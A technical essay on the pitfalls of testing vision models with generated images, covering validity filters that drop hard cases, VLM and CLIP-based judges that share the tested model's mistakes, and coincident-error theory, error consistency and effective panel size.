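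With a GAN or a diffusion model, the expected label comes only from the tester's request. If the tester asks for a pizza and the classifier answers "pizza", that is some evidence that the generator drew one. The test also needs a right answer to start from, because it looks for small changes that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

When the classifier answers "pie", either the generator drew a pie, or it drew a pizza and the classifier made a mistake. The second case is a natural failure, which is what the tester wants to find, but the pipeline cannot distinguish the two cases and drops both.

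This filter discards the largest share of valid images where the model is weakest. If a classifier fails on a share *f* of the correct images of some hazard, at most 1 − *f* of them survive. The filter discards a tenth of the good seeds if a detector recognises nine in ten overturned lorries, and all of them if it recognises none, in which case *a* is zero and there is nothing left to test. The filter can also keep a bad seed. If the generator and the classifier learned the same confusion between pies and pizzas from their shared training set, a picture of a pie passes as a pizza.

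Filtering by the classifiers' answers removed 392 of the benchmark's 1,500 seeds, or 26%. The share kept ranged from 14% for the VAE's teddy bears to 99% for several generators. The VAE's heaviest losses probably reflect bad pictures, because it reproduces complex images poorly. The diffusion model's losses on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. The filter dropped 13% of its seeds, and the classifier's ordinary error rate is about 14%, so many of the dropped images might have been valid ones that the classifier got wrong. Nobody knows how many, because the assessors saw only images that the later search produced.

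That search recovers part of the loss. It makes 25 slightly altered versions of each surviving seed and calculates a margin for each:

m(x) = p(expected class) − p(most probable other class)

The probabilities come from the classifier under test, so a negative margin means it gave a wrong answer. The search keeps the versions with the lowest margins, then combines and alters them again, for up to 250 rounds. Maryam and colleagues tried a small and a large initial step. With the large step, at least 97% of each generator's surviving seeds led to a misclassified image.

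They then asked 364 people what the misclassified images showed, and two people looked at each image. The table gives the results for the large step. A confirmed failure is a misclassified image that people found valid and that still showed its expected class.

| Task | Seeds kept of 100: VAE | GAN | Diffusion | Confirmed failures: VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 | 99 | 87 | 36 | 42 | 12 |
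| House numbers | 66 | 84 | 95 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 | 69 | 87 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 14 | 85 | 87 | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| Pizzas | 25 | 99 | 73 | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The search produced 1,104 misclassified images with the large step. Human assessors judged 62% of them valid, and 53% of the valid ones had kept their label, which leaves 363 confirmed failures. This study counts an image as invalid if the assessors disagreed about it, whereas Riccio and Tonella removed such images, so the validity rates are not directly comparable.

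Results varied widely between tasks. With the large step, people found all 73 of the diffusion model's misclassified pizza images valid, and 86% of those had kept their label. On house numbers, they found only 23% of its images valid, and 18% of those had kept their label. A larger step did not consistently make the images worse, perhaps because the search kept the altered values within the range seen in training.

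The search can make up for dropped seeds when the model gets at least some images of the hazard right. If a detector recognises one overturned lorry in ten, that lorry survives the filter, and small changes to it may lead back to the failures that the filter removed. If the detector recognises none, the search can reach an overturned lorry only by starting from an upright one and tipping it over through a long series of small changes. It would probably find some other failure first and stop.

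An easy remedy would be to show people the dropped seeds. This benchmark had 392 of them, about a third as many images as people assessed after the large-step search. Starting only from correct answers is common, and Merabishvili and colleagues added an acceptance check that uses the tested classifier's confidence. Their counts therefore provide little information about images that a classifier gets wrong from the start.

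### A validator that asks for human labels

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a company that inspects power lines. The company had photographs of equipment in South Korea and wanted to know whether its defect detector would work in Canadian weather. It used a diffusion model to add rain, fog or snow, at three intensities each, to 847 photographs, which gave 7,623 test images. Some were useless. In one, snow hid the equipment completely, and in another, giant snowflakes floated in the scene.

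The HiL-TV validator compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures of similarity, some calculated from the pixels and some from the internal features of pretrained networks. A small classifier, such as a random forest, learns from a first batch of human labels which combinations of scores indicate a valid image. It then labels the remaining images, and the validator accepts its high-confidence labels. A person labels a random batch of the others, and the validator retrains the classifier. This process repeats until every image has a label.

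To establish the ground truth, Ghobari and colleagues had two trained labellers look for distortion and invented objects, and discarded the 13% of images on which the labellers disagreed. The company's experts then checked that cracked insulators were still cracked and that sound ones had not acquired cracks. An image therefore also had to keep its expected label to count as valid, which neither DAIV nor SelfOracle can check. Of the remaining 6,493 images, 54% were valid. A second dataset held 1,574 altered CIFAR-10 images, of which 81% were valid.

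On the power-line images, HiL-TV labelled 96% correctly when people supplied 19.5% of the labels, and 99% when they supplied 43%. On the CIFAR-10 images, the same accuracies required 48.8% and 82.1% human labels. These figures overstate the accuracy of the automatic labels because they include the human labels, which are correct by definition. At 99% accuracy with 82.1% human labels, about one in 18 of the automatic labels was wrong. The human answers came from the stored labels, so the experiment did not test how tired or hurried people would respond.

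For comparison, Ghobari and colleagues also tried a filter based on a VAE's reconstruction error. On the power-line images, this error had a correlation of only 0.02 with the validity labels, while the best of the 13 measures, a comparison of features from a pretrained network, had a correlation of 0.78. They attribute the VAE's poor performance to an architecture that they had not adapted to these images. Better tuning might help, but a company without the expertise to do it would have a filter that does little better than chance.

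HiL-TV avoids part of the circularity because it checks whether an altered picture keeps its original content, not whether the tested model has seen anything similar. But every test image needs an original, and a picture generated from a prompt, such as one of an overturned lorry, has none. People also review only the images that the classifier labels with low confidence, so if it confidently rejects a picture of a new kind of hazard, no one will see it.

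### Strict and loose thresholds

A strict threshold keeps out nonsense but also discards unfamiliar hazards. No threshold can fully separate the two when some valid images score worse than nonsense, as happened with DeepXplore's handwritten digits. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 images that people could read and accepted all 18 that they could not. Because those 60 scored worse than the 18, changing the threshold could not make SelfOracle accept the 60 and reject the 18.

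*TestifAI* (2026), a newer tool, has the same difficulty with a different score. It combines several alterations of an image and uses the kernel inception distance (KID) to estimate when the result is no longer valid. KID measures how far a set of images departs from a reference set, using features from a pretrained network. The developers inspected the images and found that those with scores up to about 0.06 generally look valid. But they also found recognisable and unrecognisable images with equal scores, and near the boundary some images with higher scores were easier to recognise than others with lower scores. They describe KID as a proxy and do not claim that it measures whether an image still makes sense.

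When the filter lets a nonsensical image through and the model fails on it, a reviewer checking the failures sees the image and discards it. In Maryam and colleagues' benchmark, a reviewer would have looked at about three images for each confirmed failure, which is tolerable. But when the filter wrongly rejects an image of a hazard, nobody learns that it is missing. For a safety test, this difference favours a loose filter followed by human review of the reported failures.

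Loose filters can make a test set look more thorough than it is, and reviewing failures does not correct this. Testers sometimes judge a test set by neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the test images activate. In one of Dola and colleagues' examples, valid images reached a coverage of 69%, and adding invalid images, which DAIV had judged to be meaningless, raised it to 81%.

Dola and colleagues also built the validator into the generator, so that the search for failures rewards a high reconstruction probability. By DAIV's measure of validity, this produced 5.6 times as many valid handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers as DeepXplore alone. This saves effort, but the generator now steers away from unfamiliar hazards, so they no longer end up among discarded images that someone could sample.

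A strict filter is best justified when the product uses it too. Dola and colleagues propose pairing the network with a detector that returns an error for unfamiliar inputs instead of passing them on. If the detector in a car rejects every image that the test filter rejects, the network never processes those images, and its test can safely omit them. The detector then needs its own test on a much wider range of images. The car also needs a safe response when the detector rejects an image. A classifier can simply return "unknown", but a car approaching an overturned lorry at 100 kilometres an hour still has to brake or steer.

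## Judges that share the tested model's mistakes

Suppose a picture of an overturned lorry gets through the filter and the detector returns "lane clear". A person or a learned judge still has to recognise that this answer is wrong. A learned judge can check far more answers than a person can, but it will miss the error if it misreads the picture in the same way as the detector. The judge's chance of recognising the error is *j* in the product *r* × *a* × *j*.

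### How a judge reaches a verdict

Some judges label the picture themselves, and the test compares their label with the tested model's. Others receive the picture and the tested model's answer, and check whether the answer is right. *EvalGIM* (2024), a software library for evaluating image generators, includes a judge called VQAScore that could work the second way. It prompts a VLM with "Does this figure show {text}?" and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The text is normally the generator's prompt, but a tester could insert the tested model's answer instead.

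A judge that sees the answer may be swayed by its wording. According to *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026), VLM judges can prefer a detailed answer even when it conflicts with the picture. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links this preference to the models' over-reliance on text. A judge might therefore accept "lane clear, light rain, bridge ahead" but reject "lane clear" for the same picture.

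If the judge labels the picture itself, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Judge labels the picture correctly | Judge labels the picture wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Pass, correctly recorded | False alarm: a right answer counts as a failure |
| **Model wrong** | Failure, correctly recorded | Masked failure, if both give the same wrong answer |

Two wrong answers always match when a question has only two possible answers, but they can differ when there are more. If the detector reports a bridge and the judge reports a billboard, but the picture shows neither, the test correctly records a failure even though the judge was also wrong.

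The table also shows how far the recorded pass rate can stray from the model's true accuracy. Masked failures raise the pass rate and false alarms lower it, so, as shares of all tests,

recorded pass rate − true accuracy = masked failures − false alarms.

If a judge misses 30 failures and raises 30 false alarms in 1,000 tests, the errors cancel and the recorded pass rate is exactly right. If a reviewer then checks only the reported failures and removes the 30 false alarms, the pass rate becomes three percentage points too high.

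### CLIP in generators, filters and judges

A judge is more likely to repeat a model's mistake if the two have a component in common. In vision, that component is often CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector), the other does the same for a text, and training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

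cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. OpenCLIP and SigLIP are later models of the same kind as CLIP.

Image generators often use CLIP's text network to encode prompts. *SelfEval* (Rambhatla and Misra, 2023) names it and T5, a language model, as the two most popular choices. VLTest's filters use OpenCLIP, which Duan and colleagues preferred to SigLIP because two of the VLMs they tested, PaliGemma and Qwen3-VL, build on SigLIP. Two other VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, contain CLIP's image network.

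Some judges also use CLIP. VQAScore is based on a model called CLIP-FlanT5, as *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) explains. An older judge, CLIPScore, uses the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a picture and a text. *CLIPScore* (2021), which introduced it, warns that such scores reflect the biases of CLIP's training data.

Rambhatla and Misra show that sharing a component with the judge can change which of two generators scores higher. They compared a generator that used CLIP's text network with one that used OpenCLIP's, on three sets of prompts. On all three sets, CLIP and OpenCLIP each gave the higher score to the generator that used its own text network. Rambhatla and Misra suspect that the pictures retain traces of the network that guided them.

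This experiment graded generators, and a perception model may not get the same advantage. Generators use CLIP's text network, while VLMs use its image network, and a fault in one may not appear in the other. A car's obstacle detector may contain no part of CLIP. It would then have less in common with a VLM judge than another VLM would, although the detector and the judge may have learned from similar photographs.

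### Pictures that CLIP cannot tell apart

If CLIP gives two visibly different pictures nearly the same vector, a VLM that receives its images through CLIP will have trouble telling them apart. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for such "CLIP-blind" pairs. To find them automatically, the researchers needed a second network that could distinguish the pictures, and they chose DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. They searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

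They then looked at the pairs themselves and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model scored on a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Among the VLMs, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people.

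The researchers sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested ten CLIP-type networks on 15 pairs per pattern. Larger networks and more training data helped with only two patterns, colour and the state of an object. The best average accuracy was 39.3%, and no network exceeded 26.7% on orientation. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7.

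Nine patterns are too few for a precise correlation, but an experiment with LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, shows more directly that at least some of the mistakes came from CLIP. With visual input from CLIP alone, LLaVA answered 5.5% of the pairs correctly. When the researchers drew three quarters of that input from DINOv2, the score rose to 18.7%, but the model became worse at following instructions. Interleaving the two kinds of input raised the score to 16.7% without that loss.

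A judge that represents an overturned lorry much like an upright one may still detect that the lane is blocked. It would be less reliable at grading the tested model's answer on whether the lorry might drive off, because that depends on the lorry's orientation.

DINOv2, a differently trained network, exposed these blind spots, but the method finds only pairs that DINOv2 can distinguish. If both networks encode a wet trailer roof and a wet road similarly, the search will miss that pair.

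### Newer models and newer tests

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes the CLIP-blind test and similar ones as largely saturated, although it notes that some limits of perception remain. Later tests show large gaps in other basic visual skills. In *BabyVision* (2026), which tests abilities that children develop before language, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for people. In *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), a test of illusions and visual anomalies, the best model scored 69.2%, compared with 29.1% for guessing. That score may overstate what models see, because a model that received no pictures scored 88% on the motion illusions.

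Models have improved quickly. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored more than 20 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of three broad groups of tasks. All these tests deliberately collect difficult cases, so their scores don't measure error rates on ordinary road scenes. They do show that even a judge that is very capable overall can misread things most people see at once.

The image network is also only part of the problem. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (*Encoded but Unused*, 2026) trained small probes to check whether a VLM that answered wrongly still held the evidence for the correct answer. They estimate that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. The questions were about attributes such as colour, material and shape. CLIP handles colour and shape well, so the image network might account for a larger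 share of errors on orientation.

If many errors arise after the image network, a judge with the same image network as the tested model could still catch some of them. But a judge with a different image network may also make the same mistakes as the tested model. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes 11 questions on which three independently trained VLMs confidently gave the same wrong answer, even though their image networks had encoded the relevant part of the picture. Eleven selected questions can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that models may learn similar assumptions about what a scene should contain, such as a clear lane on a motorway, and may rely on those assumptions instead of the picture.

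### Judges grading related models

The clearest measurement of how shared errors distort a judge's verdicts comes from text models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. They used the most accurate model from each of several developers as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Because they also had the correct answers, they could compare each model's judged accuracy with its true accuracy.

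Each judge systematically overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A stronger model correctly answers some questions that the judge gets wrong, and the judge marks those answers as errors (false alarms). For weaker models, wrong answers that the judge accepted (masked failures) outnumbered false alarms.

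When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer added only two to seven percentage points to this agreement. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. Choosing a strong judge from another company therefore removes only part of the overlap, although a stronger judge also makes fewer mistakes.

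*Who Judges Matters* (2026), another study of text judges, discusses the possibility that a judge favours related models because their answers really are better. Kim and colleagues measured inflation against known correct answers, so better answers alone cannot explain the inflation they found. If their pattern carries over to images, a small detector graded by a large VLM would be like the weaker model, for which masking outweighs false alarms.

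There is less direct evidence from image judges. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven VLMs graded one another's conversations and their own. After the researchers subtracted each model's average score and each judge's general leniency, every model still favoured itself, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 points for the weakest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Some of this may be a preference for a familiar style rather than a shared visual error.

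An example from *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) is closer to masking. The VLM DeepSeek-VL2 captioned a picture of a bow as a blowgun. It later gave this caption a score of 0.940, well above the average score it gave. Most of the other judges scored the caption below their averages, so a different judge would probably have caught this error.

A judge can also mask failures without sharing anything with the tested model. In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) used VLMs to judge whether robot arms in simulated videos had completed tasks such as picking up an orange. In a pilot with 24 videos, four open-source VLMs labelled every attempt a success, yet their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was still 0.667. Saurabh and colleagues continued with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdicts did depend on what happened in the videos. But these models'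 uncertainty had little relation to whether their verdicts were right, so a tester could not use it to choose which verdicts to review.

### When the judge has an easier task

One defense of learned judges is that they don't need better perception than the tested model, because their task is easier. A detector in a moving car must process each image within a fraction of a second, often at reduced resolution, while a judge can take a minute to process the full-resolution image and may also have information about what the image is supposed to show.

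Giving the judge more pixels helps when the detector failed because the lorry was too small or blurred at the detector's resolution, but it helps much less when the judge's image network ignores the relevant feature. On the CLIP-blind pairs, increasing LLaVA's resolution from 224 to 336 pixels per side raised its score only from 5.5% to 6.0%, far less than adding DINOv2 did.

Extra reasoning time has a similar limit, because longer reasoning cannot recover something the model never took from the picture. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, OpenAI's o3 scored 60.2%, the highest among models designed to reason at length but below the best model overall. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning time.

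Checking is not always easier than answering. *MMErroR* (2026) tests VLMs on flawed reasoning about images. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 61% on that test but between 74.5% and 85.5% on the original questions. The scores may not be directly comparable, but they don't support the idea that a model good at answering will be at least as good at finding mistakes.

Giving the judge a known answer helps most. The judge in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) receives the question, the correct answer and the tested model's answer as text. It never sees the image, so it cannot repeat a visual mistake. A simulator's record of the scene can also supply the answer. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses such a record to check whether a simulated robot has opened a fridge. Both methods avoid the problem of shared mistakes, provided that the known answer is right for the image.

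That condition may fail for a picture generated from a prompt. If the judge uses the prompt as the correct label, the generator replaces the judge in the table above, and its drawing errors have the same effect as a judge's mistakes. Suppose the prompt asks for an overturned lorry and the generator draws an empty road. The detector correctly returns "lane clear", and the test records a false alarm, which a reviewer can spot. The error is hidden if the prompt asks for an empty road, the generator adds a pale trailer lying across the lane, and the detector misses it, because the detector's answer then matches the prompt. Altered photographs carry the same risk, since their labels are often no longer correct after the alteration.

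The judge can instead check the picture against the prompt. "Is there an overturned lorry here?" is an easier question than "What is in this picture?" because it names the object to look for. But if the judge also misclassifies the trailer roof as road, it will answer no. The test then discards the picture as a generator error, and the detector's real failure is not recorded.

VLTest reduces this risk because its judge starts from the original photograph and a known answer from a human-labelled dataset. The judge rejected 14.8% of the suspected failures because it classified the right answer as changed. Duan and colleagues asked people to check 200 cases that the judge had rejected for various reasons, all with both the image and the text altered. People disagreed with 5% to 15% of these rejections, depending on the task and the reason for rejection, so the judge had probably discarded some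 real failures.

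## How much shared errors hide

The number of failures a judge hides depends on how many errors it shares with the model being tested, not just on its own error rate. Suppose a detector and a judge each misread 2% of the images in a test. The judge catches every failure if they misread different images, but the test reports no failures if they misread the same images in the same way. Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. They wanted to run several versions of a program side by side and let them vote, so they needed to know how often the versions would fail together.

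### Why separately built models fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, analysed these coincident errors for NASA. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, their key idea was that inputs differ in difficulty. Let θ(x) be the probability that input x causes a failure in a program picked at random from all those that developers might have written for the task. For images, θ(x) is the share of possible models that would misread image x.

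Suppose the tested model and the judge are two separate picks from this population. On any one image the picks are independent, so both err with probability θ(x) × θ(x). The average over all images is

P(both err) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The second step rearranges the definition of variance. The term (E[θ])² is the joint error rate if the two models failed independently. Var(θ) is positive unless every image is equally difficult, so on average two models from this population fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent, even if their developers never had any contact.

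Dividing by the model's error rate gives the share of its failures that the judge hides:

hidden share = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

In a test with 10,000 images where the model and the judge each err on 2%, the model fails 200 times. If all images are equally difficult, the judge misreads 2% of those 200 images and hides four failures. Joint errors then make up 0.04% of the test.

Now suppose all the errors fall on a hard tenth of the images, perhaps those with low sun. The model and the judge each err on 20% of these 1,000 images, so they err together on 4% of them, or 40 images. These joint errors make up 0.4% of the test, and the judge misses 20% of the model's failures. Both overall error rates are still 2%, but ten times as many failures are hidden.

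This calculation assumes that the model and the judge give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, as they must when a question has only two possible answers. If they gave the same answer in only 60% of the cases where both were wrong, roughly the rate Kim and colleagues found for language models, the judge would hide 12% of the failures instead of 20%.

This judge is 98% accurate on ordinary images but only 80% accurate on hard ones, and all the failures lie among the hard images. In the product *r* × *a* × *j*, *j* should therefore be 0.8, or even lower for a hazard that nearly every possible model misreads. A tester who checks the judge on ordinary images may expect it to miss one failure in fifty, when it will miss at least one in five.

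A more accurate judge limits how many failures can go undetected, because each hidden failure requires an error by the judge. If the model errs on 2% of images and the judge on 0.2%, at most a tenth of the model's failures are hidden, even if every judge error coincides with a model error. That tenth could still include all the model's failures on one kind of image, such as images of overturned lorries.

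### Judges with different weak spots

The model and the judge need not come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs developed by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. With θ_A for the tested model and θ_B for the judge, the joint error rate becomes

P(both err) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so two methods can fail together less often than independent ones would. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) points this out in applying this theory to image classifiers.

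Suppose low sun is hard for the detector and distant objects are hard for the judge, and each condition affects a tenth of the images. If no image has both, the judge catches every failure. If the conditions coincide only by chance, 100 of the 10,000 images have both, and the detector and the judge err together on four of them, the same number as if their errors were independent. The judge misses 40 failures only if the same images are hard for both. The number of missed failures therefore depends on how far the difficult images overlap, which a tester can't infer from who developed the detector and the judge.

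Weak spots that differ at first may also become more alike over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. The same could happen if an engineer repairs the detector and the judge using the same collection of failure images. Both would improve on what the collection contains, and their remaining errors would tend to be on images it lacks.

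### Programs written separately

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as N-version programming assumed. That method runs several programs on the same input and accepts the majority's output. Their experiment used 27 programs written independently from the same requirements.

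Each program went through a million automated tests, as Ganssle recounts on his embedded systems blog, and many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the independence assumption at the 99% confidence level, but only for the one problem their programmers had solved. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

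Variety helps in some cases. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey, describes a later analysis of thousands of programs from a programming challenge website. Programmers who used different languages made different kinds of mistakes, so mixing languages made joint failures less of a problem.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 AI-written versions of a program, which differed in the language model, the software around it or the programming language. In a million tests, there were 429 cases in which versions failed together, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Most versions never failed, so the excess came from a minority.

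### Error consistency

To apply this theory to image models, a tester needs to measure how often two models err on the same images. Raw agreement is a poor measure because two models that are each right 95% of the time agree on 90% of images even if they never err on the same one.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore correct for chance. They count an agreement whenever two observers are both right or both wrong on an image. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and err independently, the expected agreement is

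expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means the observers err on exactly the same images, 0 means their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less than that.

In the example with the hard tenth, the model and the judge are both right on 9,640 images and both wrong on 40, so the observed agreement is 0.968. The expected agreement is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608. This gives

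κ = (0.968 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.18

A κ of 0.18 looks small, yet this judge hides one failure in five. When the two error rates are equal, a simple formula converts κ into the hidden share:

hidden share = e + κ(1 − e)

where e is the error rate. The table applies it to four cases. In each, the model and the judge both err on 2% of 10,000 images, all of them within the hard group.

| Hard images | Error rate on hard images | Joint errors | Observed agreement | κ | Failures hidden |
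|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 4 | 96.1% | 0 | 2% |
| One in 10 | 20% | 40 | 96.8% | 0.18 | 20% |
| One in 25 | 50% | 100 | 98.0% | 0.49 | 50% |
| One in 50 | 100% | 200 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

Observed agreement rises by only four percentage points from the first row to the last, while the hidden share rises from 2% to 100%. The formula also shows that a test can be poor even when κ is zero. If the model and the judge each misread 40% of fog pictures, and their errors are independent, the judge still misses 40% of the model's failures on those pictures.

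κ is hard to estimate for accurate models because they make few errors. At an error rate of 2%, a sample of 160 images contains about three errors by each model. One shared error among them raises κ from slightly below zero to 0.32. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) addresses this kind of uncertainty. It also mentions a variant of κ that compares the answers themselves, which would suit a tester better because masking depends on matching answers.

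### Networks and people on the same images

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann measured κ for 16 convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers at the time, all trained on ImageNet photographs. The networks and ten people sorted line drawings, silhouettes and "cue conflict" images into 16 categories. A cue conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second.

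On all three kinds of image, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. On the cue conflict images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. Between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, it was 0.711. If these two networks served as model and judge, their different designs would do little to prevent shared errors.

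Learning without labels also made little difference. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared 24 networks trained on labelled images with eight first trained on unlabelled ones. Errors were as consistent between the groups as within them.

A larger study shows that the training images matter more. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. To separate the effects of training data and architecture, they compared ResNet-50 with other networks on five of the sets. The table gives κ for each pair.

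| Compared with ResNet-50 | Main difference | Sketches | Stylised | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Architecture | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S, a vision transformer | Architecture | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | A much more restricted architecture | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | Training images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

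Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of each photograph with the style of a painting. A ResNet-50 trained on these images shared fewer errors with the standard ResNet-50 than VGG-16 did on all five sets. But the difference was very small on silhouettes, and the low overlap on stylised images is unsurprising because the network had trained on similar images. Architecture can also matter when it severely limits what a network can learn, as it does in BagNet-9.

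Geirhos and colleagues hypothesise that networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts, such as recognising an elephant by its skin, which fits the circularity charge well. If each model erred on 2% of road images, both gave the same wrong answer whenever both erred, and the κ values for VGG-16 held, the judge would miss 57% to 75% of the failures. For the network trained on different images, the range would be 11% to 68%. These figures are rough illustrations, because κ depends on the images and nobody measured these pairs on roads.

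The same study also found that, on sketches, a few models with very large training sets, including CLIP, made errors more like people's than like those of standard networks. A web-trained judge might therefore share relatively few errors with a detector trained on a carmaker's archive. The pairs of pictures that CLIP cannot tell apart suggest that such a judge might share more errors with another web-trained model.

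These experiments are five or six years old, and more recent measurements mostly compare models with people. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests web-trained vision models on new kinds of distortion, reports a κ of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. Those values suggest that a person would still catch many of such a model's errors, particularly if given more than a fifth of a second to look.

People also share errors. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which studies how people and models group visual elements, the average κ between two people was 0.489, and individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A second human reviewer may therefore add much less than an independent check would.

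Few comparable figures exist for pairs of current vision models. To find out how many errors a 2026 detector shares with a particular VLM judge, a tester has to measure the overlap on labelled images of the relevant hazard.

### What a panel of judges adds

An obvious remedy is to ask several judges. If k judges have equally variable errors with an average pairwise correlation ρ, the average of their errors varies as much as the average of

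n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. When two judges have equal error rates, ρ is the same as κ. With ρ at zero, ten judges count as ten, and with ρ at 1 they count as one. For any positive ρ, n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, so a ρ of 0.5 limits even a very large panel to the value of two independent judges.

The measurements below all come from language models that judged text. They may not carry over to VLMs that judge pictures.

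In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

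The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. In a simulation where judges had the same error rates but made their errors independently, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

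Some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. Choosing one judge from each developer did not help either, and asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar loss when judges chose the better of two responses. Their ten judges were five small open models, each with two prompts. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

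More capable judges were more accurate, but they shared more of their remaining errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average accuracy of 92% on one set of 400 comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. All three were wrong on the same comparison 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Six such models from four developers, combined with five small open models, were equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, because errors correlated only weakly between the two groups.

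But a higher effective number did not make the panel more accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. Hossain and colleagues stress that n_eff measures the loss of independent information and does not predict the accuracy of a vote. It is most useful to testers who would otherwise count every vote as a separate observation. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, counting votes that way made one system appear significantly better, while a test that counted each item once found no significant difference.

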